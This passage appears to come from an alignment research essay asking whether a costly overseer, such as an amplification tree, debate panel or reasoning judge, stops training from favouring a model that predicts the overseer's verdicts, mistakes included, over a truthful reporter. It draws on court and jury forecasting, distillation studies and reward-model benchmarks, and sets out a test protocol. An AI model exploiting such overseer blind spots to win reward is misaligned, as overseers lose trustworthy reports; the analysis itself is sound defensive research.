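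*Grutter v. Bollinger* and *Gratz v. Bollinger*, both from that term, were about the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, by the law school in *Grutter* and for undergraduates in *Gratz*. All six facts were the same in both cases, so the trees had to forecast the same vote from O'Connor, which was to reverse. She voted to reverse in *Gratz* but to affirm in *Grutter* because the two policies used race in different ways, a difference the six facts did not capture.

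The experts did significantly better on cases about the powers and procedures of the courts, though there were only eight such cases that term. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* concerned whether the wording of a statute prevented a case from moving to federal court. All three experts correctly forecast a unanimous decision to affirm, while the trees forecast a 5–4 reversal.

### Two centuries of votes

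Katz and colleagues forecast about 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 justices' votes from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many classification trees, with about 1,500 inputs on each case and justice. For each term they trained it only on earlier terms, so it couldn't learn from the decisions it was forecasting.

Always guessing "reverse" would have done badly over this period, because for most of its history the Court upheld more rulings than it overturned. Katz and colleagues therefore compared the forest with a rule that guesses whatever was most common over the previous ten terms. The forest got 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes right, compared with 67.5% and 66.2% for the rule. Katz and colleagues chose ten terms knowing that this length worked almost best over the whole record, which gave the rule a small unfair advantage. Even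 so, the forest's gain on case outcomes is small for so many inputs. It correctly forecast only half of the reversals, compared with 47% for the rule.

The forest did worse against these simple guesses after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, and Katz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Court had changed systematically. A forecaster that gives every past case equal weight adapts even more slowly. In 2015, guessing the most common outcome in the Court's entire history still meant guessing "affirm", decades after reversals became the norm. A learned predictor could have the same trouble if a developer replaced the people or models that judge a tree's leaves.

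One of the forest's inputs, the time since oral argument, comes from the deliberation itself. It is informative because the Court's quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. Nobody knows the full delay until the decision arrives, so the forest may be a little less accurate for forecasts made on the day of the argument. A reporter could get a similar clue from how long an amplification tree had been running, without reading any of its leaves.

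Tests of language models on past decisions carry a greater risk of leakage, because the models' training text may include news reports of the outcomes. A fair test would use decisions made after the models' training cutoff, or unpublished verdicts.

### The first ballot

Jurors often vote early in their deliberations. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct these first ballots. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that Kalven and Zeisel found the first-ballot majority's preferred verdict became the final verdict over 90% of the time. Always guessing "guilty" would have been right for about 67% of the juries in their research that reached a verdict.

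A later project by the National Center for State Courts gave questionnaires to jurors in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) reports that juries convicted 89% of the time when at least eight of the twelve jurors favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when at least eight favoured acquittal. *The Hung Jury* (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2003) gives slightly different figures for the same project. Of 89 juries with a strong majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. Two juries with strong majorities never reached agreement. Predicting the verdict the majority favoured would therefore have been right in about 90% of these 160 trials, while always predicting "guilty" would have been right in about half.

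The first ballot predicts the verdict poorly when it is close. Of the ten juries in Kalven and Zeisel's data that split evenly, half convicted. In a later study, 71% of 24 such juries did. Close ballots also lead to more hung juries, and people can often tell beforehand which trials will be difficult. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, juries hung in 10% of the trials where the judge thought the evidence was close, and in 2% of those where it was clear and easy to follow. A predictor could use the same information to flag the verdicts it is likely to get wrong.

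Kalven and Zeisel went too far in concluding that deliberation mattered little, because jurors had usually argued for a while before the first vote. In the later project, only about two in ten jurors said that vote came right at the start, and four in ten said it came in the middle or later. All of them had also heard the whole trial by then. Predicting a verdict from the first ballot is therefore closer to sampling a tree's leaves than to guessing from the question alone.

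Jurors' opinions were less stable than their verdicts. Waters and Hans found that 62% of jurors changed their minds at least once, and 24% did so during deliberations. By the most conservative count, 38% of juries included someone who would privately have reached a different verdict. A predictor can forecast a jury's verdict without tracking these changes or private disagreements.

Data from an imitation of the overseer can mislead a predictor. In mock-jury experiments, two-thirds majorities for conviction won 67% of the time, and two-thirds majorities for acquittal won 94% of the time. Waters and Hans found no such asymmetry in the real felony trials they studied. A predictor trained on mock juries would predict too many reversals when most jurors want to convict.

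### Fast answers and slow ones

Trial records don't show what the same people would have answered after a few seconds. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected both fast and slow judgements. They hoped that many fast judgements, which are easier to collect, could make up for a shortage of slow ones. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a web page from Ought, the research organisation that took part, relates this work directly to training on an amplification tree, comparing the early rounds of such training to predicting slow human judgements.

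Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people in two tasks. In one, people estimated quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. In the other task, people judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

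They then trained several methods to forecast a particular person's final probability, using either all the slow answers in the training data or only about 3% of them. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. For example, forecasting 50% for someone who answers 80% gives an error of 0.09.

| Forecast | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% |
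|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on people's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| People's average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The regression's error was 29% lower than the constant guess's on estimates and 10% lower on politics. It didn't use the wording of the question or the identity of the person, so it couldn't forecast answers to a question that nobody had answered yet. Having about 33 times as many slow answers barely improved the neural network.

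Evans and colleagues blame the dataset for much of this. The fast and slow answers were too similar, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models they tried overfitted. They concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good test of predicting slow judgements. Language models are also much better now than in 2018, so the failure is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

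The row for the correct answer is more relevant to the defence. It gives the score of a truthful reporter that knows every answer and states it with full confidence. This reporter did worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. A forecaster that knew both the truth and how people typically respond to it did much better, but on estimates the regression beat that forecaster without knowing any correct answers. Training on these judgements would select the predictor over the truthful reporter. These overseers had at most eight minutes and often guessed, so a truthful reporter would be at less of a disadvantage with a more careful overseer.

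### Ten million choices

Centaur started with far more knowledge than the networks of 2018. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The experiments contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training added only 0.15% to the model's parameters and took about five days on one graphics processor.

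Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person made. The table shows their logarithmic scores converted to geometric mean probabilities. Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
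| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The untrained Llama was almost as good as the specialised models on familiar experiments. A reporter inside a large language model may therefore need fewer verdicts than the chess networks needed labels. The specialised model for the gambling task did only slightly better than chance (33%) when a third option was added.

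Centaur's result on logical reasoning is much weaker. Binz and colleagues kept this subject out of the training data and based the questions on the Law School Admission Test. If participants chose among that test's usual five options, an even guess would have given the right choice a probability of 20%, about the same as Centaur did. The extra training still improved on Llama, but Llama is a weaker model and easier to beat than the base rate.

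People also tended to take longer on choices where Centaur spread its probabilities more evenly, and this uncertainty explained more of the variation in response times than Llama's did. In a study of economic games, however, Centaur was 64% accurate when forecasting human responses and 35% accurate for an artificial agent with matched statistics. An overseer built from AI models might therefore be harder for it to predict than a panel of people.

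Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about this interpretation, including whether reproducing people's behaviour indicates a shared underlying mechanism. A shared mechanism matters to the defence mainly on questions unlike those in training, where a model that had learned how people reason should do better than one that had learned only which answers they usually give.

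### Using theories without simulating them

Modelling the structure of an argument doesn't always help predict which argument a person will choose next. The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) describes experiments with 204 people in 102 deliberations, in which simple learned models predicted this better than formal models of which arguments support or attack each other. The learned models were right roughly 75% of the time or more, using clues such as a person's earlier arguments and how closely two arguments were connected.

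Theories of behaviour can improve a learned predictor. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) found that the best forecasts came from giving a learning system certain theories as inputs, especially when data were limited. The most useful theories were based on basic properties of human and animal learning, and were very different from the mainstream theories that focus on departures from rational choice. A developer could similarly give a predictor a rough description of the overseer's habits, which would add little computing to each prediction.

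### How accurate a predictor has to be

The share of a constant guess's errors that a forecaster removes gives a fairer comparison between subjects than accuracy alone.

| Decision | Constant guess or simple rule | Forecast | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court outcomes, 2002 term | 63% (average of 35 terms) | 75.0% | 32% |
| Supreme Court outcomes, 1816–2015 | 67.5% | 70.2% | 8% |
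| Supreme Court votes, 1816–2015 | 66.2% | 71.9% | 17% |
| Felony verdicts, from a strong first-ballot majority | about 51% | about 90% | 80% |

The jury forecast is by far the best, but it is the only one that uses votes from inside the deliberation. It also covers only trials with a strong majority, which excludes the hardest cases. The court forecasts include both easy and close cases, and they do worst where the outcome depends on details missing from their inputs.

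In the earlier scoring example, a predictor had to disagree with the overseer on fewer than 4.9% of questions to beat a truthful reporter that disagreed on 3%. None of these forecasters comes close. But the limit rises if the overseer makes more mistakes. Kalven and Zeisel also asked judges how they would have decided their jury trials, and the judges agreed with the juries 78% of the time. Suppose a truthful reporter agreed with juries equally often and used 200 units per question. It would score 0.24, and a 10-unit predictor would beat it with any disagreement rate below 23.9%. Always guessing "guilty" gives a disagreement rate of about 33%, so the predictor would need to make about 28% fewer errors than that, a slightly smaller reduction than the classification trees achieved in 2002.

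## Models trained on the verdicts of amplification, debate and long reasoning

Developers of AI overseers often build the predictor themselves, whereas the researchers who forecast court decisions had no part in running the courts. The central step of iterated amplification, the 2018 method behind the amplification tree, is training a model to predict the overseer with little computation. Later methods train one model to give the verdict that several models would reach by discussion, or that one model would reach after a long written analysis. Their results show how closely a learned predictor can match the overseer's verdicts when the developer wants it to succeed.

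### A model that learns from a team of its copies

Each round trains the model to give, on its own, the answer that a human reached with its help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the simplest version of this step imitative amplification. At first the model's help is useless, so the model learns only the simple answers that the human can give unaided, then builds up to harder ones.

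In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at once. The expert, H, answered sample questions with the model's help, and the system recorded every subquestion and answer. A second network learned from these records to predict H's decisions. That network took H's place in working with the model to answer many more questions, and the model trained on the results. The method contains two learned predictors, one that predicts how H splits questions and combines answers, and one that predicts the final answer H would reach with copies of the model.

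They tested it on five puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to one of the 64, no two to the same place, and the task is to find where a number ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. H can look up the result of a single application. To find where 5 ends up after 13 applications, H asks the model where 5 goes after six, asks where that number goes after six more, and looks up the last one. The other puzzles involve chains of assignments to variables, sums over the inputs that match a pattern, shortest routes through a network, and labels shared by connected points.

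The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per puzzle from the expert, H, which was a hand-written program in these experiments, while the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The trained model answers the question without splitting it. For 63 applications of the rule, splitting the question all the way down takes 63 separate lookups, but the model uses nine layers, six to read the rule and three to answer. Christiano and colleagues expected this, writing that the trained model may solve a task in a totally different way from H and may learn rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They counted this as an advantage, since splitting can be much less efficient.

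The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also slightly less accurate on each new level of question than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the model to get one right. Suppose the model is right on 99% of questions at some level, each question at the next level needs two such answers, and nothing corrects the mistakes. Five levels up, each answer depends on 32 of the original ones, so the model would be right about 72% of the time.

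These puzzles have exact answers and can be split up in obvious ways. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions. The results show only that a small network can learn to give the answer of a long procedure without running it, if training raises the difficulty in steps.

### Predicting where an argument will end

Evan Hubinger proposed a related method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, M, predicts what a human judge will think of a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes whatever argument it expects to move the judge furthest from M's prediction. M makes a new prediction after each argument, and the exchange continues until the predictions settle. Training scores each of M's predictions against the judge's final opinion, and rewards the adversary for how far each argument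 moves M's next prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a city should build a certain transit design, and M first predicts that the judge will end up 70% confident that it should. The adversary points out that the cost estimate is ten years old, and M lowers its prediction to 40%. The adversary then argues that building costs have hardly changed since, M raises its prediction to 60%, and no further argument changes it. If the judge does end up 60% confident, M's first prediction was 10 points too high. After enough training, M should predict 60% from the start on questions like this one, and the adversary can then gain nothing by arguing.

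Hubinger compares M's prediction to a price in a betting market. A trader who can change the outcome makes money whenever the price mispredicts the final outcome, so a stable price already reflects everything such traders could do. After training, the developer keeps M and discards the adversary. M then predicts what the judge would think after a long argument, without the argument taking place. It might work out the arguments internally or guess from the type of question, and the scoring rewards both equally.

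The method reproduces the judge's mistakes. Hubinger acknowledges that training might settle into a state where false arguments convince the judge more than true ones, and hopes that letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself would expose lies. In the vault example, if no argument can reveal to the owners that someone rigged the camera, M should predict that the owners will believe the diamond is safe.

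A reader objected that M can at best predict the judge's opinion after a limited number of arguments, whereas a debate of the same length can represent a vastly larger tree of arguments. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers. Two debaters can locate their disagreement by halving the list ten times, but working out the total in front of the judge takes 1,023 additions. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's own predictions for the two halves of the list, leaving the judge one addition. The reader answered that the judge would then be trusting M on sums he can't check, and that training might reward M for agreeing with its own errors. Citing M's predictions would also make the judge's work much shorter, and so presumably easier to imitate.

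Almost nobody has tested the method. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, written for a 2024 course, Holmes built a toy version and showed that publicly available language models could play the roles, but had not yet written the training code. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the method to systems of several language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate.

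### One model in place of a panel

Training a model on the output of a slower procedure is called distillation. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried it with four slow methods. They ran each method several times on unlabeled questions, kept the questions it answered consistently, and trained the model to give the final answer immediately. This worked for a method that first removes opinions and irrelevant details from the prompt, for one that rephrases the question before answering, and for a judge that scores an answer on separate criteria and then merges the scores. The distilled model sometimes did better than the slow method it was trained on.

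The exception was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. The model couldn't learn to skip the steps on hard mathematics problems, and The Decoder's article *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* took its headline from that result. The judge with separate criteria, which is a small amplification tree, distilled successfully. A tree of that depth therefore offers little protection against having its verdicts predicted, but a long sequence of dependent steps may offer more.

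Keeping only consistent answers also makes the training questions easier. If an overseer's verdicts on close transit decisions vary from run to run, this filter removes them, and the predictor learns from the clear decisions.

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to do the work of a panel of judges that compares two answers to a question. Three models give separate verdicts, discuss the question if they disagree, and pass it to a final judge if they still disagree. In one example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both answers say 16 hours. One panellist prefers the clearer answer. Another points out that both are wrong because the shirts dry at the same time, and the final judge calls it a tie.

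Qian and colleagues started with 20,000 comparisons that people had made on the website Chatbot Arena. They kept about 8,500 transcripts in which the panel's verdict matched the person's, and trained their model to write such transcripts itself. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult comparisons, the model agreed with the reference verdict 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the best other model, which had 70 billion parameters. On the easier RewardBench, it led by much less, 91.3% to 90.5%. Training on a further 200 to 500 labelled examples for each benchmark raised its scores to 77.9% on JudgeBench and 93.3% on RewardBench.

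Their model takes less computing than running several large models, but it still writes out the whole discussion, so it is closer to a step-by-step simulator than to a learned predictor. Its verdicts also depended partly on the order of the two answers. When Qian and colleagues swapped the answers, the verdict did not change to match in about 17% of the JudgeBench comparisons.

The filter makes these results less informative about the defence. Qian and colleagues could discard the panel's mistakes because a person had already judged every comparison. *AgentArk* (2026) describes a similar filter, which keeps only the parts of a debate that reach the known correct answer and uses them to train a single model. When an overseer judges questions that no person can answer, the developer cannot check its verdicts and must train on its mistakes too. A truthful reporter and a predictor give different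 answers on those mistakes, so removing them from the training data removes the predictor's main advantage.

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) is closer to the situation the defence has to handle, because creative writing has no answer key. Some models argue for the strengths of a piece and others for its weaknesses, a judge model weighs the arguments, and another model reviews the judgement and may overturn it. The final verdict becomes a training label, so any systematic mistake by this panel would pass into the labels.

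*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) illustrates how much computation a developer can save. On computer science, physics and biology questions from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, a debate used about 16,770 tokens per question, 27 times the roughly 630 used by a single small model. Training used few debates, from 205 in computer science to 1,000 in mathematics. In physics, 832 of the 974 debates ended within two rounds.

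If the physics training debates used as many tokens each as the test debates, they took about 21 million tokens in total. A distilled model that uses as few tokens as the single model would save that many after about 1,000 answers, ignoring the computing for training. The savings were much smaller in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where the trained models still reasoned in writing and their responses were only 22 to 36% shorter than before training.

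### Judges that score at once and judges that reason first

Many reward models read a question and an answer and output a score in one pass. Others write an analysis before they decide. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. RewardBench is a general set of comparisons, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content. Their models, called BR-RM, first choose a few criteria that matter for the question and note possible problems, then read the answers again with those in mind.

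| Reward model | Reasons first | Seconds per comparison | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | No | 0.25 | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Yes | 10.3 | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| BR-RM, 8 billion | Yes, in two stages | 9.5 | 91.0% | 85.0% | 71.8% |
| BR-RM, 14 billion | Yes, in two stages | 15.9 | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% |

On RewardBench, the model that scores at once was the most accurate of the four. On RM-Bench, the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM made fewer than half as many mistakes, but took about 64 times as long per comparison.

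If two judges each choose between two answers, and one is right 85.9% of the time and the other 70.9%, they must disagree on at least 15% of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 35%. Suppose BR-RM were the overseer in the earlier scoring example. It is wrong on 14.1% of the RM-Bench questions, so a truthful reporter that uses 200 units would score 0.161. A 10-unit predictor would beat that score only if it disagreed with BR-RM on fewer than 16% of questions. The fast judge could do that only if it were also wrong on nearly every question BR-RM got wrong.

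On RewardBench, the same calculation is inconclusive. INF-ORM and BR-RM disagree on somewhere between 3% and 12.8% of questions, and the predictor wins if that rate is below 9.8%. INF-ORM wasn't trained to predict BR-RM's verdicts, and a model of the same size that was would probably agree with BR-RM more often.

These models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares the same small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning gave the best accuracy on ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning questions, but used 1.3 to 2.9 times as many arithmetic operations. The accuracy gap was largest on difficult chat. Giving the non-reasoning judge a reference answer from a stronger model narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

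*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small models as judges of whether a solution was correct. Each model was tested with 10 tokens to give its verdict and with up to 8,192 tokens to reason first, and it saw the correct answer both times. The table gives accuracy over nearly 65,000 judgements on mathematics, science and general questions.

| Judge | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
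|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges did better with the quick verdict. They could see the correct answer, so they often only had to compare two numbers. On general questions, eight of the 13 did better when they reasoned first.

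Average accuracy can hide large differences between subjects. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 is almost equally accurate overall with quick verdicts and with reasoning. But on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, its accuracy rose from 71.4% with a quick verdict to 94.6% with reasoning. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that this judge's reasoning hardly matters, and would miss that its quick verdicts on WinoGrande are wrong about five times as often.

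### Reading the verdict before the reasoning

The most direct comparison is between a model's verdicts on a question before and after it reasons. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a way to make this comparison for multiple-choice decisions. The system processes the question once and immediately reads the probability the model gives each answer letter. The model then writes out its reasoning from the same starting point, and the system reads the probabilities again.

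Both readings have the same form, so a developer can measure the share of questions on which the preferred letter changes. That share is the disagreement rate for a reporter that gives the model's first guess. The method also gives the confidence of each guess, so a developer or a reporter could save computing by running the reasoning only on uncertain questions.

A model's internal state can also contain information that its first guess doesn't show. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that, before a language model finishes writing its chain of thought, its internal representations contain information about whether that reasoning will succeed. This information need not include the answer. For example, a model might represent that a problem is too hard for it without representing which wrong answer it will give. But a reporter inside the overseer's own model could use the signal to decide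 when the model's first guess is likely to match the final verdict.

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, December 2025) tests how well models solve math problems without writing out any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Greenblatt made models answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, then estimated how long a person takes on the problems a model solves half the time. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, and Greenblatt notes that timing real people would be better.

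Greenblatt also found that models could solve longer problems when the prompt repeated the question or included filler text. A reporter can therefore do extra computation without writing out any reasoning, although a penalty on computation would still apply.

A later study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covered 43 benchmarks in several subjects. The length of task that the best models could do without written reasoning doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR had earlier found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning, about half Redwood's overall figure. The two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

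If both trends continued for two years, the length of task that models can do would grow about 16-fold with written reasoning and about fourfold without it. An overseer that writes out its reasoning would therefore move further ahead of a reporter that answers in one pass. This supports the defence, but the tasks measured require a full solution, whereas a reporter only has to guess a verdict. Redwood Research's results also partly reflect memory, because some of the benchmark questions test factual recall.

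### Did the reasoning add little, or did training absorb it?

Suppose a learned predictor agrees with a slow overseer on 97% of questions. The overseer's long procedure may rarely change the answer a quick judge would give, in which case the developer can use the quick judge and lose almost nothing. Or the procedure may matter a great deal, and training may have stored its results in the predictor's weights. The developer would then still need the slow overseer for new kinds of questions.

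A developer can tell these cases apart by measuring how often the fast model agrees with the overseer before training the model on any verdicts. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 97% | The long procedure adds little |
| 70% | 97% | Training absorbed the procedure's results |
| 70% | 72% | The verdicts resist this predictor |

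*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares models that answer immediately with models that reason first, although it scores them against known outcomes instead of an overseer's verdicts. The models forecast which research ideas will succeed, and the test questions come from a separate research group. An untrained Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 2.7% when it answered immediately and 20.1% when it reasoned first. After training to answer immediately, it scored 63.4%. Four versions trained with reasoning scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, and two of them beat the model trained to answer immediately.

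Reasoning added 17 points before training and at most four afterwards, so on this task training replaced most of what reasoning had contributed. But 2.7% is a very low starting point, and part of the improvement may have come from learning to give a valid answer. A developer using this comparison would need a starting model that already answers in the right format.

How often a predictor agrees with the overseer doesn't show whether the long procedure improves the verdicts. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), several models debated how the parts of written arguments relate to each other. Debating every item corrected 249 of the initial answers and made 236 correct ones wrong. A predictor that gave the initial answer would have disagreed with the debate on at least those 485 items, yet it would have been almost as accurate as the debate. Verdicts can therefore be hard to predict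 because the procedure adds errors.

The debates helped when the initial answer was uncertain. When the first model was confident, 62% of the changes made the answer worse. Limiting debate to uncertain items meant debating only 14% of all items.

Other debates have lowered accuracy overall. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) compared the majority vote of several models before and after they exchanged reasons, and found that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Debate made Laddha and colleagues' small judges less accurate in every configuration they tried. Jiao and colleagues' judge was most accurate with two stages of analysis and got worse with three or four. In all these cases, doubling the overseer's computation would not have improved accuracy, and perhaps not protection either.

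A developer can check whether the procedure is adding noise by running the overseer twice on the same questions. A predictor can agree with one run more often than a second run does. For example, if the overseer gives its usual verdict 95% of the time on each question, two runs disagree on 9.5% of questions, while a predictor that always gives the usual verdict disagrees with a single run on only 5%.

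Another comparison is to train a second predictor on a quick judge's verdicts. If this predictor agrees with the slow overseer as often as the one trained on the slow verdicts, the slow procedure contributed almost nothing that a predictor could learn. If it agrees much less often, the slow verdicts contained information that the quick ones lacked. Both predictors must be the same size and train on the same number of labels, or the comparison would also reflect those differences.

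High agreement with the overseer before training doesn't necessarily show that the procedure adds little, because current models may have already learned something close to the overseer's verdicts from earlier training on large numbers of human and AI judgements. A developer can reduce this problem by inventing the facts that the questions depend on, such as the costs and routes of an imaginary city. The model can't have seen verdicts about that city, though it may still have learned how overseers usually weigh costs against routes.

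## How to test whether an overseer's cost protects it

Before relying on an overseer's cost for protection, a developer can compare how often a learned predictor disagrees with the overseer to how often a truthful reporter would. Nobody has published this comparison for an amplification tree, but it requires only standard training runs, many verdicts and some questions with known answers.

### Questions, verdicts and predictors

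The developer first fixes the set of questions, because every later figure depends on it. The questions should have the same sources and the same mix as those in the planned training. For the transit tree, they would be pairs of designs with the documents that the tree reads. The developer then sets some questions aside for testing. If pairs from the same city are in both the training and test sets, the predictor can reuse what it learned about that city's tunnelling costs. That is a fair test for a reporter that will judge new designs for familiar cities. To test how the predictor would do in an unfamiliar city, the developer has to keep whole cities out of the training labels.

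Some test questions need answers that the developer knows without asking the overseer. For designs that cities have already built, the developer can look up the costs and passenger numbers. The developer can also invent a city and fix the facts in advance, or ask specialists who have information the overseer lacks.

The verdicts have to come from the full overseer, with the same workers and settings as in the planned training, because a shortened version may be easier or harder to predict. Seeing a trend takes at least three label counts, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, with the smaller sets inside the larger ones. With 2,000 more verdicts for testing, this takes about 418 million units for the 4,096-leaf tree, about ten times as much as the 10,000 labels in the earlier example. If that is too much, a developer can stop at 10,000 labels but will have to extrapolate further.

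At each label count, the developer trains predictors with several computing budgets, such as 10, 100 and 400 units per question. Each predictor should start from the strongest pretrained model available, preferably the one the reporter will be part of. Several runs at each setting help, because a single run can fail by chance. The developer should choose the best run using a small separate set of verdicts, because choosing it by its score on the test questions would make the predictor look better than it is.

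A plot of the results shows disagreement against label count, with one line per computing budget and logarithmic scales on both axes. A line is straight if every tenfold increase in labels cuts disagreement by the same proportion.

### The error rate that sets the limit

Suppose the model knows the right answer to every training question, and the verdicts are all yes or no. A truthful reporter then disagrees with the overseer exactly where the overseer is wrong, so its disagreement rate is the overseer's error rate, e. Without a computation penalty, training favours the predictor once its own disagreement rate, d, falls below e.

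With a penalty of λ per unit, a truthful reporter that uses t units per question scores e + λt, and a predictor that uses c units scores d + λc. The predictor therefore wins when

d < e + λ(t − c).

With a 3% error rate, this gives the 4.9% limit from the earlier scoring example. Making the overseer more accurate lowers the limit, but its cost doesn't appear in the formula.

The predictor's rate has to be measured on questions it hasn't trained on, since a large network can memorise 10,000 verdicts. If training uses each label only once, it scores each answer before the model has learned from that label, so the rate on new questions is the right one to compare. Repeated passes let the model lower its score by memorising, which gives imitation a further advantage that the formula leaves out.

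The assumption that the model knows every answer also favours the defence. If the model is wrong on 5% of questions, independently of the overseer, a truthful reporter disagrees with the overseer on 7.7% of them, and a predictor can outperform it by a wider margin. A developer can estimate this disagreement rate by training another model on known correct answers and measuring how often it disagrees with the overseer. That model stands in for the truthful reporter, although it has learned only from questions whose answers someone could find out.

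How often several overseers agree can be a misleading guide to their error rate, so it can't always replace known answers, which are hard to collect. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations in which a pair of supervisors give identical answers and the models trained on those answers make identical predictions. A model trained on a given supervisor's answers ends up less accurate than that supervisor in one situation and more accurate in the other. Any method that uses no known answers will be wrong about which is more accurate at least half the time in one of the two situations, however many unlabelled questions it has. The proof covers only models that respond linearly to their labels, but the same information is missing for any model, because agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the overseers make.

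### How many labels the predictor needs

Suppose the 4,096-leaf tree is wrong on 3% of questions, and a 10-unit predictor disagrees with it on 12% of test questions after 1,000 labels, 8% after 10,000 and 5.3% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in labels removes about a third of the disagreements. If the trend holds, the disagreement rate is 12% × (2/3)^k, where k is the number of tenfold increases beyond 1,000 labels. It reaches 4.9% at k = 2.21 (about 160,000 labels) and 3% at k = 3.42 (about 2.6 million labels).

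| Labels | Disagreement | Units for labels, 4,096 leaves | Units for labels, 1,048,576 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% (measured) | 4 million | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 8% (measured) | 41 million | 10 billion |
| 100,000 | 5.3% (measured) | 410 million | 105 billion |
| 160,000 | 4.9% (extrapolated) | 660 million | 170 billion |
| 2.6 million | 3% (extrapolated) | 11 billion | 2.7 trillion |

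The last column assumes that the larger tree is no harder to predict. A developer who trains on 10,000 verdicts is safe from this predictor because 8% is well above either limit, but one who trains on 200,000 verdicts with the penalty is not. The tree's cost can therefore protect the truthful reporter by limiting how many labels the developer can collect. This result does not depend on how much computing a step-by-step simulator would need.

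With human workers, the limit on labels is much tighter. At one minute per leaf, 160,000 verdicts would take about 5,500 people working full-time for a year. But a truthful reporter may need many labels too, and a developer who keeps collecting verdicts after the first training run will eventually pass the limit.

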